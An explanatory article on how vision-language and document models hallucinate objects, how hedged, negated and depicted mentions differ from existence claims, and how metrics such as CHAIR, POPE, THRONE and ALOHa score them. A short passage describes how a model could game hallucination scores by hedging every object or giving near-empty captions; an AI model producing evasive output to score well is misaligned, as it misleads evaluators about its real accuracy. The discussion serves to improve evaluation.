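# Existence claims and hedged descriptions in the output of vision-language and document models

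## What does a description claim to be there?

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. People use these models to caption photographs, answer questions about pictures, and transcribe scanned documents or look things up in them. The output is usually fluent, but it sometimes describes things that are not in the image, an error researchers call hallucination. They commonly measure it by picking the object words out of a caption and checking each one against a list of the objects that human annotators marked in the image. This check works only if a caption containing the word "car" also claims that there is a car. Many ordinary sentences mention an object without claiming that it is there. For example, "No cars are visible" correctly describes an empty street, but a naive count would treat "cars" as a hallucination.

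### How the text comes about

*THRONE* (Kaul, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains that most vision-language models join an image encoder to a language model already trained to generate text. The encoder turns the image into vectors, and a connector module converts those vectors into a form the language model can process alongside the words of the prompt.

The text then comes out one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Countering the Over-Reliance Trap*, write the step as

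$$y_t \sim p(y_t \mid v, x, y_{<t})$$

where $v$ is the image, $x$ the prompt and $y_{<t}$ everything the model has written so far. The model computes a probability for each possible next token and picks one. Answers about documents come about in the same way, with a scanned page as $v$ and a question or an instruction to transcribe as $x$. Nothing in the formula fixes how much the image has to contribute. If the caption has already described a table laid with plates, "fork" is a likely next word whatever the photograph shows.

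Liu and colleagues measured how much the image contributes to each next-token prediction in LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open model. At each step they computed the next-token probabilities with and without the image, then compared them using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence fell sharply after roughly the first fifth of a caption. In a sample of 100 captions, the share of hallucinated object words was about ten times as high in the remaining four fifths as in the first. *From Token Correction to Claim Admission* (2026) reports a more gradual increase over 1,500 captions from LLaVA-1.5, with 4.12% of object mentions hallucinated in a caption's first claim, 6.81% in the second, 9.74% in the third and 17.92% from the fourth onwards.

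The order of description, rather than the accumulating text, may explain part of why hallucinations tend to appear later in a caption. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, point out that models tend to describe large, conspicuous things first and leave until later the small ones, which are harder to recognise. When they prompted models to begin with the least obvious elements, hallucinations could appear much earlier in the caption.

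Chen and colleagues also tested the source of hallucinations more directly. They took a caption with a hallucinated object, replaced the photograph with a blank grey image, and checked whether the model still predicted the same word at that point. If it did, the word probably came from the model's language component. If the prediction changed, the image had contributed to the error, perhaps because the encoder represented an ambiguous shape badly. They found hallucinations of both kinds.

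There is some evidence that the model often has better visual information than its caption reflects. Liu and colleagues asked the model to name any element of the image in a single word or phrase, so that no earlier description could influence the answer, and measured the probability it gave each object named in the caption. Real objects received a higher probability than hallucinated ones 85% of the time, compared with 69% when using the probabilities from the caption itself.

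Documents offer a starker case, because parts of a page can have no readable text left. In *When Low CER is Not Enough*, Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) ran vision-language models on 175 scanned pages from the archives of the Uruguayan dictatorship. They told models that accepted free-form prompts not to invent missing text and to mark unreadable passages as "ilegible". On a patch with no recoverable text, most of the models they compared still wrote plausible words. These words differed between models, which suggests that they came from learned language patterns and not from the page. Some models also added names to fully legible lists of names. *Seeing is Believing?* (2025) gives a similar example, in which Qwen2.5-VL-7B reports values that a degraded document image does not contain.

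Gardella and colleagues reserve "hallucination" for linguistically plausible text that has no visual evidence or contradicts what is visible. Mistaking an "e" for a "c" on a worn page is an ordinary recognition error. An invented word is more troublesome because a reader who has only the transcription sees nothing odd in it.

### Assertion and presence

The wording of a description determines whether it claims that an object is there, but not whether the object is actually there. Hsu, Kirtane and Huang (2026) build a benchmark on this distinction in *Not Every Mention Is a Claim*, using 25,497 object mentions from the captions of five models. An object mention is an occurrence in the output of a word for a kind of object, such as "dog" or "bench".

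Each mention requires two separate judgments, whether the text asserts that the object is in the image and whether the object is present. A reader can and should make the first judgment without seeing the image, because knowing what it shows can lead them to interpret the sentence charitably or harshly. The second depends only on the image. Hsu and colleagues kept the two judgments apart. They had GPT-4o read the captions without the images and label what each mention asserts. For presence, they used the annotations of COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs in which people have marked objects of 80 kinds.

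The two answers combine as follows.

| | Object present | Object absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Text asserts that it is there** | Supported claim | Hallucinated claim |
| **Text names it without asserting that** | Non-assertive mention | Non-assertive mention |

Any mention in the top row is an existence claim, but only those in the top right cell are hallucinations. A metric that records only presence merges the two cells on the right, so it counts a correct denial as an error.

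The bottom row is a single class because a hedged mention is a guess rather than a claim, even when the object is present. "There may be a cat on the sofa" asserts the same thing whether or not a cat is there. Presence is still worth recording for these mentions, since it shows whether a model tends to use "may be" for things that are missing.

The classes concern existence only. If a caption describes a red handbag as blue, the claim that there is a handbag is supported, and the colour is a separate mistake. The same goes for a document answer that correctly reports a signature on a contract but attributes it to the wrong person.

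### Naming without claiming

Hsu and colleagues sort non-assertive mentions into four kinds, according to why the text names the object without claiming that it is there.

A **hedge** marks the writer's uncertainty, as in "possibly a remote control" or "there may be a cat on the sofa". A hedged description presents the object as a possibility without claiming that it is there.

A **negation** names an object to claim that it is absent, as in "no people are visible". The claim can be wrong, but if a caption reads "there is no car" when a car is in plain view, the error is a missed object rather than an invented one.

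In a **depiction**, the object appears only as a picture, a logo or a piece of writing. "A poster of a horse" commits the writer only to the existence of a poster. Something horse-shaped may well be visible in the photograph, and a model that mentions it has read the image correctly, even though no horse is present.

A **purpose** mention names what something in the scene is for, or what somebody in it is waiting or looking for. "A bench for people to sit on" describes a bench, which may be empty. Verbs such as "wait for" and "look for" work the same way, because a person can wait for a bus that is not there. Kaul and colleagues show a caption of a fruit shop in which the arrangement of the bananas makes "an appealing presentation for customers". The caption does not claim that any customers are present, but CHAIR, a word-matching metric from 2018, treats "customers" as a mention of a person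 and counts a hallucination.

The mix varies a good deal between models. In the benchmark, hedges make up 51% of the non-assertive mentions from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, while purpose mentions are the largest group for LLaVA-1.5 (40%) and depictions for InternVL3-8B (45%). Nor do the four kinds cover everything. "A road where cars usually drive" makes a general remark about cars and fits none of them, so Hsu and colleagues left such mentions out. They also dropped compounds like "hot dog", in which the word does not refer to a dog at all. (Some wordings are hard to place even within the four kinds, hedges above all.)

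### A worked example

Suppose that a model produces this caption:

> A man sits on a bench, waiting for a bus. A handbag rests beside him, and there may be a dog behind the bench. A poster shows a horse. No cars are visible.

Of the objects the caption names, the image contains only the man, the bench and the poster. Seven of the named objects belong to COCO's 80 categories. The count excludes the poster because COCO has no category for it. The caption uses "bench" twice, but it is listed once below.

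| Object | Wording | Asserted? | Present? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | "A man sits" | Yes | Yes | Supported claim |
| Bench | "on a bench" | Yes | Yes | Supported claim |
| Bus | "waiting for a bus" | No | No | Non-assertive: purpose |
| Handbag | "A handbag rests beside him" | Yes | No | Hallucinated claim |
| Dog | "there may be a dog" | No | No | Non-assertive: hedge |
| Horse | "A poster shows a horse" | No | No | Non-assertive: depiction |
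| Car | "No cars are visible" | No | No | Non-assertive: negation |

Five of the seven objects are absent, but the caption makes a false existence claim about only one of them, the handbag. It mentions the handbag as plainly and confidently as it mentions the man. The same sentence would be a supported claim if the photograph were retaken with a handbag on the bench. "There may be a dog" would still be a hedge if a dog were in the photograph, although the guess would then be right.

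### What goes wrong when a score misreads a hedge

A score that counts the dog in "there may be a dog behind the bench" as a hallucination penalizes the model exactly as much as if it had written "there is a dog behind the bench". Somebody who relies on captions because they cannot see the picture would surely want to know which of the two sentences the model had grounds for. Worse, as Hsu and colleagues observe, a developer could improve such a score by making a model hedge or negate less often, without changing how often it hallucinates.

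This miscount used to matter less. On random images, non-assertive mentions make up 1.3% of LLaVA-1.5's object mentions, and 28.2% of its existence claims are hallucinated, so real errors far outnumber spurious ones. For the four newer models that Hsu and colleagues tested, the non-assertive share is 4.2% to 5.0%, and the hallucination rate has fallen to between 5.7% and 8.9%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B produces nearly as many non-assertive mentions as hallucinated claims. Some of those mentions are of objects that are present, so a presence check doesn't count them as errors, but the rest are still numerous relative to the hallucinations that the score is meant to measure.

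The opposite policy is to ignore hedged claims when scoring. A model could then put "possibly" in front of every object and never be marked down for a hallucination. "There may be a man, possibly on what could be a bench" would never count as false, but it is close to useless as a description. Scores that look only at false claims already have a similar weakness. Kaul and colleagues note that a model could answer "a natural scene" to every image in a test, correctly name a single object in one answer, and receive a perfect CHAIR score, because the only object it named was not hallucinated. For the same reason, Liu and colleagues report a second measure alongside CHAIR that also rewards a caption for covering what is in the image. Hedging every claim would be an even easier way to avoid penalties, because the model would not have to leave anything out.

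Hedges are harder to classify than denials. Nobody would read "no cars are visible" as a weak claim that there are cars, but "possibly a bird" tells the reader something about the chance of a bird, and Hsu and colleagues accept that one could call it a weak claim. They label hedges non-assertive, which they describe as a convention. This seems sensible for counting hallucinated claims, since saying that something may be present is not claiming that it is. But it doesn't follow that hedges should go unpenalized. A model that writes "there may be a dog" under every photograph of an empty bench is giving bad information, even if it never claims that a dog is there.

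## How can a hedge be told from an existence claim?

Whether a hedged caption claims that there is a dog depends on which part of the sentence the hedge makes uncertain. "A dog, possibly a beagle, sleeps on the rug" claims that there is a dog and hedges only the breed, while "An animal, possibly a dog, sleeps on the rug" claims only that there is an animal. A search for hedge words near "dog" would treat the two captions alike, because "possibly" is close to "dog" in both.

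### What a hedge covers

Linguists call the word or phrase that signals uncertainty the cue of a hedge, and the part of the sentence that is uncertain its scope. In *The BioScope corpus*, Vincze, Szarvas and colleagues (2008) had annotators mark cues and scopes in more than 20,000 sentences from radiology reports, biology papers and abstracts. The radiology reports are fairly similar to captions, since a radiologist also looks at an image and writes down what is there, what is not and what might be.

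The annotators marked the smallest cue that expresses the uncertainty and the largest scope the grammar allows. An adjective before a noun usually covers only the noun phrase, as in "possible pyelonephritis". The scope of "may" or "suggest" runs from that word to the end of the clause. The scope of "seem" and "appear" also includes the subject, because "the treatment seems to be successful" means the same as "it seems that the treatment is successful". The scope of "or" includes the alternatives on both sides.

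Farkas, Vincze and colleagues (2010) explain in *The CoNLL-2010 Shared Task* that scopes are made so large because a reader can then disregard the marked span and usually still take facts from the rest of the sentence. In their example "Mild bladder wall thickening raises the question of cystitis", if you delete everything from "raises" onwards, the thickening is still a finding, but the text no longer mentions cystitis. The same test distinguishes the two captions above. Deleting "possibly a beagle" still leaves a description of a dog on the rug, whereas deleting "possibly a dog" leaves only a description of an animal.

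Deletion removes too much when the hedge's scope contains something the writer takes for granted. In "the dog's owner appears to be nearby", the scope is the whole sentence, so deleting it removes the dog along with the owner, even though the sentence makes little sense unless there is a dog.

A hedge's scope often includes things that are not in doubt. *Linguistic scope-based and biological event-based speculation and negation annotations* (Vincze, Szarvas and colleagues, 2011) compared BioScope with Genia Event, a corpus whose annotators judged each biological event separately. In the 8,942 sentences that the two corpora share, 1,295 events were inside a hedge's scope and labelled "probable" in Genia, while another 3,761 were inside a hedge's scope but did not have that label. In a hand-checked sample of such mismatches, which also included negations, 68% involved one event nested in another.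 For example, if a paper's data "suggest" that certain changes are a key mechanism, the hedge's scope includes the changes, but only their role as a key mechanism is in doubt.

It is safer to deny the uncertain part than to delete it, because whatever a sentence takes for granted survives denial. "The dog's owner is not nearby" still implies a dog. That gives a test for any mention in a sentence with a hedge:

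1. Find the hedge and decide what it makes uncertain.
2. Rewrite the sentence so that the uncertain part is false, and leave everything else alone.
3. If the new sentence still states or implies that the object is there, the original mention is an existence claim. Otherwise the mention is a hedge.

| Wording | With the uncertain part false | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "An animal, possibly a dog" | "An animal, but not a dog" | Animal: existence claim. Dog: hedge |
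| "A dog, possibly a beagle" | "A dog, but not a beagle" | Dog: existence claim |
| "There may be a dog" | "There is no dog" | Dog: hedge |
| "A bowl or plate" | "A plate, not a bowl", or the reverse | Bowl and plate: hedges, but one of them must be there |
| "The dog's owner may be nearby" | "The dog's owner is not nearby" | Dog: existence claim. Owner's presence: hedge |
| "The image appears to show a dog" | "The image does not show a dog" | Dog: hedge |

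### Where the test needs care

A caption that says "possibly a dog" usually also asserts that something vaguer is present, such as an animal or a brown shape. If the caption asserts an animal and the object is a cushion, that existence claim is false. A count based on COCO's 80 categories would miss the error because "animal" is not one of them.

"A bowl or plate" is most accurately recorded as a single claim, which is false only if neither object is present. Scoring it as two claims would count an error when a table holds only a plate, even though the description is true. Treating both words only as hedges would miss the error when the table holds neither. The word "or" does not always signal uncertainty. Vincze and colleagues counted it as a hedge in 98% of its occurrences in radiology reports but in only 9% in scientific abstracts. Captions contain both uses. For example, "no cars or people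 are visible" expresses no doubt.

Whether a mention of "the dog's owner" is a claim that the dog exists depends on the preceding text. If the previous sentence was "There may be a dog behind the bench", then "the dog" refers to that possible dog, and the remark about its owner adds no new claim that the dog exists. If nothing earlier casts doubt on the dog, the mention is an existence claim. The sentence also assumes that the dog has an owner, but a person who is "nearby" may well be outside the frame.

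In "The image appears to show a dog on a sofa", the phrase "appears to show" hedges both the dog and the sofa. Some writers use such a phrase out of habit, and it then gives no information about this particular dog. A reader can't detect the habit from one caption, though, and the wording is still a hedge. It seems best to apply a hedge only to its own sentence. If the caption continues "The dog wears a red collar", the writer has dropped the caution, and the second mention of the dog is an existence claim. Otherwise one phrase at the top could turn a whole page of flat assertions into hedges.

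Cue words can mislead. "A dog appears in the background" asserts that a dog is there, and a BioScope sentence about larvae that "appear" two days late is also a plain statement. When a radiology report describes swelling of the lymph nodes that "cannot be completely excluded", the phrase expresses uncertainty even though it contains a negative word.

Annotators disagree about hedges more than about negations. Vincze and colleagues measured the agreement between two annotators with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, treating one annotator's marks as the correct answers. Agreement on hedge cues was 84 in radiology reports and 79 in abstracts, compared with 91 for negation cues in both.

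Farkas and colleagues ran a competition with 23 teams, in which the best system reached an F1 of 86.4 at identifying which sentences in biology papers contained a hedge. The best score for marking the cue and its scope was 57.3. The scope scoring was strict, since one misplaced boundary made the whole answer wrong, and the systems date from 2010, but detecting a hedge is still clearly easier for programs than marking its scope.

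### What readers take from "may" and "appears"

The test assumes that wording alone determines what a text asserts. Research on event factuality, meaning whether a text presents an event as real, has examined that assumption in news reports. Saurí and Pustejovsky (2009), in *FactBank 1.0 Corpus documentation*, treat factuality as relative to a source, because different people in a report may present the same event differently. FactBank therefore assigns each label to a pair consisting of an event and a source. If an article reports that some experts predict trouble for the beer industry, the trouble is probable according to the experts, while the article's author takes no position. Similarly, the writer of the caption "a sign warns of a dog" asserts that there is a sign but attributes the claim about the dog to whoever put up the sign.

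The labels distinguish certain, probable and possible events, each in a positive and a negative form, and there is a further label for events on which the source takes no position. FactBank's annotators had instructions to go only by the words and to ignore how trustworthy a source was. They agreed well, with a kappa of 0.81. Kappa corrects agreement for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

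where $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the annotators agree and $p_e$ the share on which they would agree by chance.

de Marneffe, Manning and Potts (2012), in *Did It Happen?*, gave 642 of these sentences to ordinary readers. Ten people judged each sentence, and the only guidance was to decide whether the event happened or would happen. At least six of the ten chose the same label for 78% of the sentences, and all ten agreed on 26%. On about a quarter of the sentences, two labels drew at least three votes each. Many of the disagreements concerned degree. Kappa was 0.53 with the full set of seven labels and rose to 0.66 when the labels were merged into positive, negative and unknown.

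In three example sentences with "may", readers divided about evenly between "possible" and "probable", and one answer out of thirty was "certain". Answers varied more for "appeared". For a sentence in which Saddam Hussein "appeared to accept" a treaty, six readers chose "possible", two "probable" and two "certain". The researchers picked these examples rather than sampling them at random, but the results suggest that readers notice a hedge even when they disagree about its strength.

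Readers also inferred more than the text stated. Among the sentences with a majority label, FactBank has 156 events on which the author takes no position, and for 94 of them most readers chose "certain". These were usually reported statements that people believe, such as a company saying that its finance chief has resigned. A reader may likewise believe there is a dog when the caption never asserted one. FactBank's narrower question of what the text commits its author to seems right for counting hallucinated claims, because otherwise the count would depend on how trusting the readers are. Finding out whether captions mislead people would still require testing readers.

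### How NAME-Bench labels a mention

The labels in NAME-Bench, Hsu and colleagues' benchmark, also rest on wording alone. The five models captioned COCO images in response to a single prompt, "Provide a detailed description of this image.", with a limit of 128 tokens per caption. Labelling then took five steps.

1. A pattern search found every word that names one of the 80 COCO categories, including plurals and a list of synonyms. The list omits loose terms such as "table" and "seat", which often refer to something outside the category.
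2. GPT-4o read the captions, six per request. It first decided whether each word referred to the object at all. It then labelled the mention as existential, non-assertive or ambiguous and copied out the phrase behind its decision. Hsu and colleagues discarded the ambiguous mentions.
3. COCO's annotations determined whether the object was present.
4. GPT-4o read each non-assertive mention again, with its caption and the copied phrase, and chose the mechanism by which the text avoids a claim. Fixed rules converted its answers into the four kinds. A word such as "no" or "without" in the phrase made the mention a negation, except in a depiction like "a sign that says no dogs".
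5. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, looked for compounds such as "toilet bowl".

The researchers also removed the category "orange", because the judge often mistook the colour for the fruit.

Since non-assertive mentions are rare, Hsu and colleagues collected extra ones. They make up 7,197 of the 25,497 mentions, and 3,083 of them are hedges. The hedges cover 45 to 71 of the object categories, depending on the model, and beds, couches and trains are among the common ones. The negations cover eight categories at most and are nearly all about people and cars.

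Two people independently relabelled 250 of the mentions. They agreed on 91.8% of the usage labels, which gives a kappa of 0.79. Kappa is much lower because about four fifths of the sample came from the non-assertive kinds, so chance alone would produce a good deal of agreement. Averaged over the two people, GPT-4o's usage label matched the human one 90.9% of the time. Where they agreed on usage, they also agreed on the kind of mention 92.1% of the time, ranging from 82.6% for hedges to 98.9% for negations. BioScope's annotators also agreed less often on hedges than on negations.

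That check is better at finding false hedges than missed ones. Its 250 mentions included only 50 that GPT-4o had labelled as existence claims, and none of the ambiguous ones that the researchers had discarded. GPT-4o may have labelled some hedges as existence claims, because the prompt for step 2 illustrates non-assertive mentions with purposes, capacities, a general remark and a denial, but not with a hedge. Only the prompt for step 4 gives an example of a hedge ("what appears to be a dog"), and a mention reaches that step only if the judge has already decided that it is non-assertive. A sample of 50 existence claims is too small to estimate how many hedges were missed.

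The rule for negations has a similar gap. "It is not clear whether there is a dog" expresses doubt, but if GPT-4o copied out that phrase, the rule would classify the mention as a negation because the phrase contains "not".

A judge that does well on average can also fail on the sentences that need interpretation. Jiang and de Marneffe (2021), in *He Thinks He Knows Better than the Doctors*, found this with BERT, a much earlier language model. BERT scored well on most factuality datasets by using surface patterns associated with particular labels, but it failed where a reader has to reason about what the writer means. GPT-4o is far more capable, so the result doesn't carry over directly, but it is a good reason to check hedges separately, as Hsu and colleagues did, rather than rely on one overall accuracy figure.

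The benchmark is also narrow in that all five models are open and all the images come from COCO, and a prompt that asked for caution might well produce different hedges. COCO's annotators overlooked some objects, so a few of the hallucinated claims are probably true. About 45% of the mentions that GPT-4o first labelled non-assertive are missing from the benchmark, but most of these are compounds rather than real mentions. Valid mentions that fit none of the four kinds make up 6% to 13% of the initial labels, depending on the model.

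### "Analysis" and "unsure" are different categories

Earlier work on vision-language models also separated some text from plain description, but by subject matter rather than by how firmly the writer asserts it. *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2023) introduced M-HalDetect, a dataset of detailed image descriptions that annotators divided into segments, often shorter than a sentence. They labelled each segment accurate, inaccurate or analysis. The analysis label covers interpretation and complex reasoning about the scene, but an implausible analysis counts as inaccurate.

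Annotators used a fourth label, "unsure", as a last resort when they could not decide among the other three, so it does not identify hedges. They might label "There is a dog behind the bench" as "unsure" if the picture is too dark to check, even though the model expressed no doubt. The hedged sentence "there may be a dog behind the bench" has no obvious place in the scheme. One annotator could call it analysis, and another could look for the dog, find none and mark the segment inaccurate.

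*FaithScore* (2023) treats interpretive text similarly in its human evaluation. Annotators label each part of a sentence "descriptive" if it objectively describes visual information and "analytical" otherwise, and they skip the analytical parts. They break the descriptive parts into atomic facts (statements that make one point each) by correcting a first list from ChatGPT, then compare every fact with the image.

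Whether a hedge is checked depends on whether the annotator first labels it analytical or descriptive. If the annotator labels "there may be a dog" analytical, nobody checks it. If the annotator labels it descriptive, it has to be rewritten as an atomic fact, and if the rewrite drops "may", the claim counts as a hallucination when there is no dog.

Interpretation and hedging sometimes coincide, as in "the man is probably waiting for a friend", but an interpretation can also be confident ("the family is celebrating a birthday"), and a description of something visible can be hedged ("possibly a remote control"). Neither scheme can therefore replace labels that record what the text asserts.

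### Is a hedge a weak claim?

The scope test can be used to identify hedges but not to decide whether a hedge should count as a claim, which is partly a matter of convention. The choice of convention matters only for mentions like "there may be a dog". "A dog, possibly a beagle" counts as a claim that a dog is present under either convention.

The best argument for keeping hedges apart from existence claims is that an empty yard makes "there is a dog" false but not "there may be a dog", so only the first would have to be retracted. The same principle applies to medical records. Vincze and colleagues note that a hospital may face a penalty for over-coding if it codes an uncertain diagnosis as a definite one. For text mining in general, they advise discarding whatever falls within a hedge's scope or presenting it separately from the facts.

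The argument for calling a hedge a weak claim is that readers still infer something from it. In the examples from de Marneffe and colleagues, readers nearly always answered "possible" or "probable" when a sentence used "may", though they should have answered "unknown" if the word withdrew all commitment. A caption also leaves most objects in the world unmentioned, so naming a dog, even tentatively, suggests that something in the picture looked like one. On this view, a hedge weakens a claim without cancelling it, and FactBank's separate labels for probable and possible events record this more faithfully than a choice between "claim" and "no claim".

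Hsu and colleagues tried both conventions, and their main conclusion about detectors still held when they relabelled every hedge as an existence claim. A caption's hallucination count is more sensitive to the choice. The caption about the man on the bench contains one hallucinated claim if hedges are not claims, and two if they are. Anyone who publishes a hallucination rate should therefore say which convention they used and report the hedges separately, so that readers can recalculate the rate under the other convention.

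## How do caption metrics score a hedged object?

Anyone who runs a standard caption metric adopts its rule for whether a hedged mention such as "there may be a dog" can count as an error, often without noticing. CHAIR counts the dog as hallucinated if there is no dog, ALOHa never counts it as hallucinated, and THRONE decides by a vote among language models. POPE does not score captions, so the question does not arise.

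### CHAIR matches words

*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) introduced CHAIR because the metrics then in use, which compare a caption with captions written by people, could give a higher score to a caption that mentioned an object not in the image. In one example, a model describes a woman "sitting on a bench" that isn't there, and this caption scores higher than one that doesn't mention a bench on two of three standard metrics.

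The main form of CHAIR is a simple ratio:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{absent objects named}}{\text{all objects named}}$$

A second form, $\text{CHAIR}_s$, is the share of captions that name at least one absent object.

To find the objects, a program splits the caption into words, makes plurals singular and looks each word up in a list of synonyms for COCO's 80 categories, so that "player" counts as a person. It handles compounds separately, so that "hot dog" doesn't count as a dog. An object counts as present if COCO's annotators outlined it in the image or if a human-written caption for the image mentions it. Rohrbach and colleagues found that they needed both sources. People call a coffee table a "table", although COCO's only table category is for dining tables, and people who write captions leave out much of what they can see.

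Nothing in this procedure looks at the words around the object. In the caption about the man on the bench, the program finds a person, a bench, a bus, a handbag, a dog, a horse and a car. If none of the human captions names any of the five absent objects, the result is

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{5}{7} \approx 71\%$$

Only three of the seven mentions are existence claims, and one of those is false, so the rate of hallucinated claims is 33%.

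The error rate has to exclude non-assertive mentions from both the numerator and the denominator. If you remove the bus, dog, horse and car only from the errors, the rate becomes one in seven, or 14%. That is too low, because it counts as correct four claims that the caption never made.

An entirely accurate caption can score even worse. If an empty street is captioned "No cars are visible", $\text{CHAIR}_i$ is 100%, because the only COCO object the caption names is not in the image.

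CHAIR also applies the same word matching to the human captions. If one annotator had written "a man waiting for a bus", CHAIR would add the bus to its list of objects present in the image. It would then not count the model's "waiting for a bus" as an error, but it would also accept "a bus stands beside him".

These problems mattered less in 2018, when captioning models wrote one short sentence with little room for a hedge or a denial. Today's descriptions are much longer, and small changes in the prompt can shift the score. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) asked several models for "a short caption" and then for "a brief description" of the same kind of images. $\text{CHAIR}_i$ rose from 10.5% to 18.8% for LLaVA and from 14.8% to 30.2% for mPLUG-Owl. LLaVA also went from scoring slightly better than MultiModal-GPT to scoring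 slightly worse.

Researchers still use CHAIR on long descriptions. For example, *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) asks models to describe an image in detail, allows up to 512 tokens, and applies the 2018 formula unchanged.

### POPE asks the model directly

Li and colleagues designed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) to avoid parsing captions. It shows the model an image and asks questions such as "Is there a dog in the image?" Half of the questions are about objects in the image and half are about absent ones. POPE picks the absent objects at random, by how common they are in the whole dataset, or by how often they appear alongside the objects in the image. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) illustrates the third method with a snowboarding scene, where the model might be asked whether there are skis. Each method produces a set of 3,000 questions.

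The score includes accuracy, precision, recall and the share of questions that the model answers with "yes". The last figure helps identify models that agree with everything. On the random version, LLaVA answered "yes" to 95% of the questions, and 54% of its answers were correct, barely better than chance.

POPE doesn't have to separate claims from mentions, because the question supplies the word "dog" and a "yes" or "no" commits the model to an answer. Hedging can still cause trouble if the model is allowed to answer freely. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* distinguishes several ways of extracting the answer, including searching the generated text for "yes" or "no". An answer such as "Possibly, behind the bench" contains neither word, so whoever runs the test has to decide how to treat it.

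The larger limitation is that a model's answers to direct questions are poor evidence of what it writes unprompted. Kaul and colleagues give an example in which LLaVA-1.5 describes a man hanging clothes on a line at the back of a moving car. The description doesn't mention a traffic light, but when they asked the model whether there was one, it wrongly answered that there was and that the man was near it.

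They also ranked eleven models by POPE and by their own metric for free descriptions. The rank correlation was 0.2, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. POPE's questions cover at most 12 of the 80 categories per image, so they extended it to every category and every image in the COCO validation set, but the correlation rose only to 0.4. POPE is useful for measuring whether a model accepts an object that somebody else suggests, but it cannot replace a metric that scores captions.

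### THRONE puts the caption to a vote

Kaul and colleagues designed THRONE to use the context of each mention, so that the "customers" in their fruit-shop caption would no longer count as people in the photograph.

1. The vision-language model receives each of 5,000 COCO images with the prompt "Describe this image in detail."
2. A judge model reads the description, without the image, and answers "yes" or "no" to whether a given object is there. It does so for all 80 categories, which makes 400,000 questions.
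3. Three judges each answer three versions of the question. The judges are Flan-T5 models, small open language models with between 250 million and 3 billion parameters. One version asks whether the object is in the image, another whether the text implies that it is, and another whether the text explicitly mentions that it is.
4. If all nine answers agree, THRONE accepts the result. If they don't, it drops that object for that description.
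5. THRONE compares the remaining answers with COCO's annotations. Precision $P$ is the share of objects judged present that really are present. Recall $R$ is the share of present objects that the judges found in the description.

It then combines precision and recall in an F-score:

$$F_\beta = (1+\beta^2)\,\frac{P \cdot R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

Kaul and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.5, which gives precision more weight than recall, because false positives are mostly hallucinations. For the main score, they average precision and recall across categories so that very common categories, such as people, don't dominate.

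Including recall fixes one weakness of CHAIR, because a model can no longer get a perfect score by saying almost nothing. How the score treats a hedge depends on the votes. Take the caption about the man on the bench, and suppose that the photograph contains no COCO objects besides the man and the bench, so that recall is 1. A judge that reads the caption correctly says "yes" to the person, the bench and the handbag. Precision is then 2/3 and $F_{0.5}$ is 0.71. If the judges also say "yes" to the dog, the horse and the bus, precision falls to 2/6 and $F_{0.5}$ to 0.38. If the judges disagree about the dog, THRONE drops it, and it has no effect on the score. (The real metric pools thousands of descriptions, so a single caption barely moves it.)

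Kaul and colleagues compared THRONE and CHAIR with human judgment on 165 descriptions, 15 from each of the eleven models. The two metrics disagreed on about 30% of all descriptions, and the researchers deliberately included a higher proportion of these in the sample.

| Descriptions | Share of all descriptions | CHAIR's errors | THRONE's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metrics agree | 69.7% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
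| Metrics disagree | 30.3% | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Weighted estimate | | 8.8% | 4.3% |

The THRONE paper reports a precision of 96% for THRONE and 91% for CHAIR in judging hallucinations. Most of THRONE's remaining errors came from COCO's definitions. For instance, COCO counts a computer monitor as a television, but a language model that reads "monitor" doesn't classify it as one.

This is good evidence that THRONE is more accurate than CHAIR overall, but it is very little evidence about hedges, because the models of that time rarely hedged. Only 1.3% of object mentions from LLaVA-1.5, one of the eleven models, are non-assertive. A metric could get all of those mentions wrong and still be right 96% of the time.

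### ALOHa takes hedged objects out

In *ALOHa*, Petryk, Chan and colleagues (2024) deliberately accounted for hedges. They noticed that some captioning systems use words like "possibly" and "maybe" to convey uncertainty, and they considered it unfair to penalize a caption for an object mentioned only as a possibility. Their six-step metric also isn't limited to COCO's 80 categories.

1. ChatGPT lists the visible objects in the caption, along with their adjectives. The prompt instructs it to write "(possibly)" after any object the caption is uncertain about, so "there may be a Frisbee" becomes "Frisbee (possibly)". If the caption offers alternatives, ChatGPT lists them together with "or".
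2. ChatGPT makes a similar list from the human captions for the same image. A separate program that detects objects in images adds what it finds.
3. ALOHa deletes every object marked "(possibly)" from the caption's list, which the researchers call the candidate set. It keeps such objects in the reference list.
4. For alternatives such as "fork or knife", ALOHa tries each object in turn and keeps the best result.
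5. An embedding model, which turns text into vectors, measures how similar each object in the candidate set is to each reference object. ALOHa then pairs the two lists one to one, choosing the pairs with the highest total similarity.
6. Each object's score is its similarity to its partner, from 0 to 1, and the caption's score is the lowest of these:

$$\text{ALOHa} = \min_{c \in C} \text{ALOHa}_o(c)$$

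where $C$ is the candidate set and $\text{ALOHa}_o(c)$ the score of object $c$. A low score points to a hallucination. Petryk and colleagues use the minimum because they don't want several correct objects to make up for an invented one.

The penalty for naming the wrong object is smaller when that object is similar to the right one. If the photograph shows a dog, "wolf" lowers the caption's score less than "potato" does. A less specific caption can also avoid a penalty. If the reference list contains "white shirt", "purple shirt" loses points, but "shirt" alone does not.

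In the caption about the man on the bench, ALOHa removes the dog. It keeps the handbag, and if the reference list contains nothing similar, the whole caption gets a low score. The results for the car, the bus and the horse are harder to predict. The prompt limits ChatGPT to objects that are visually present but has no rule for objects described as absent, awaited or shown on a poster, so the outcome depends on how ChatGPT interprets the sentence.

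The rule for alternatives correctly scores "a bowl or plate" as one claim, whereas CHAIR checks the two words separately. In one example from Petryk and colleagues, CHAIR counts "table" as hallucinated in a caption that says "chair or table".

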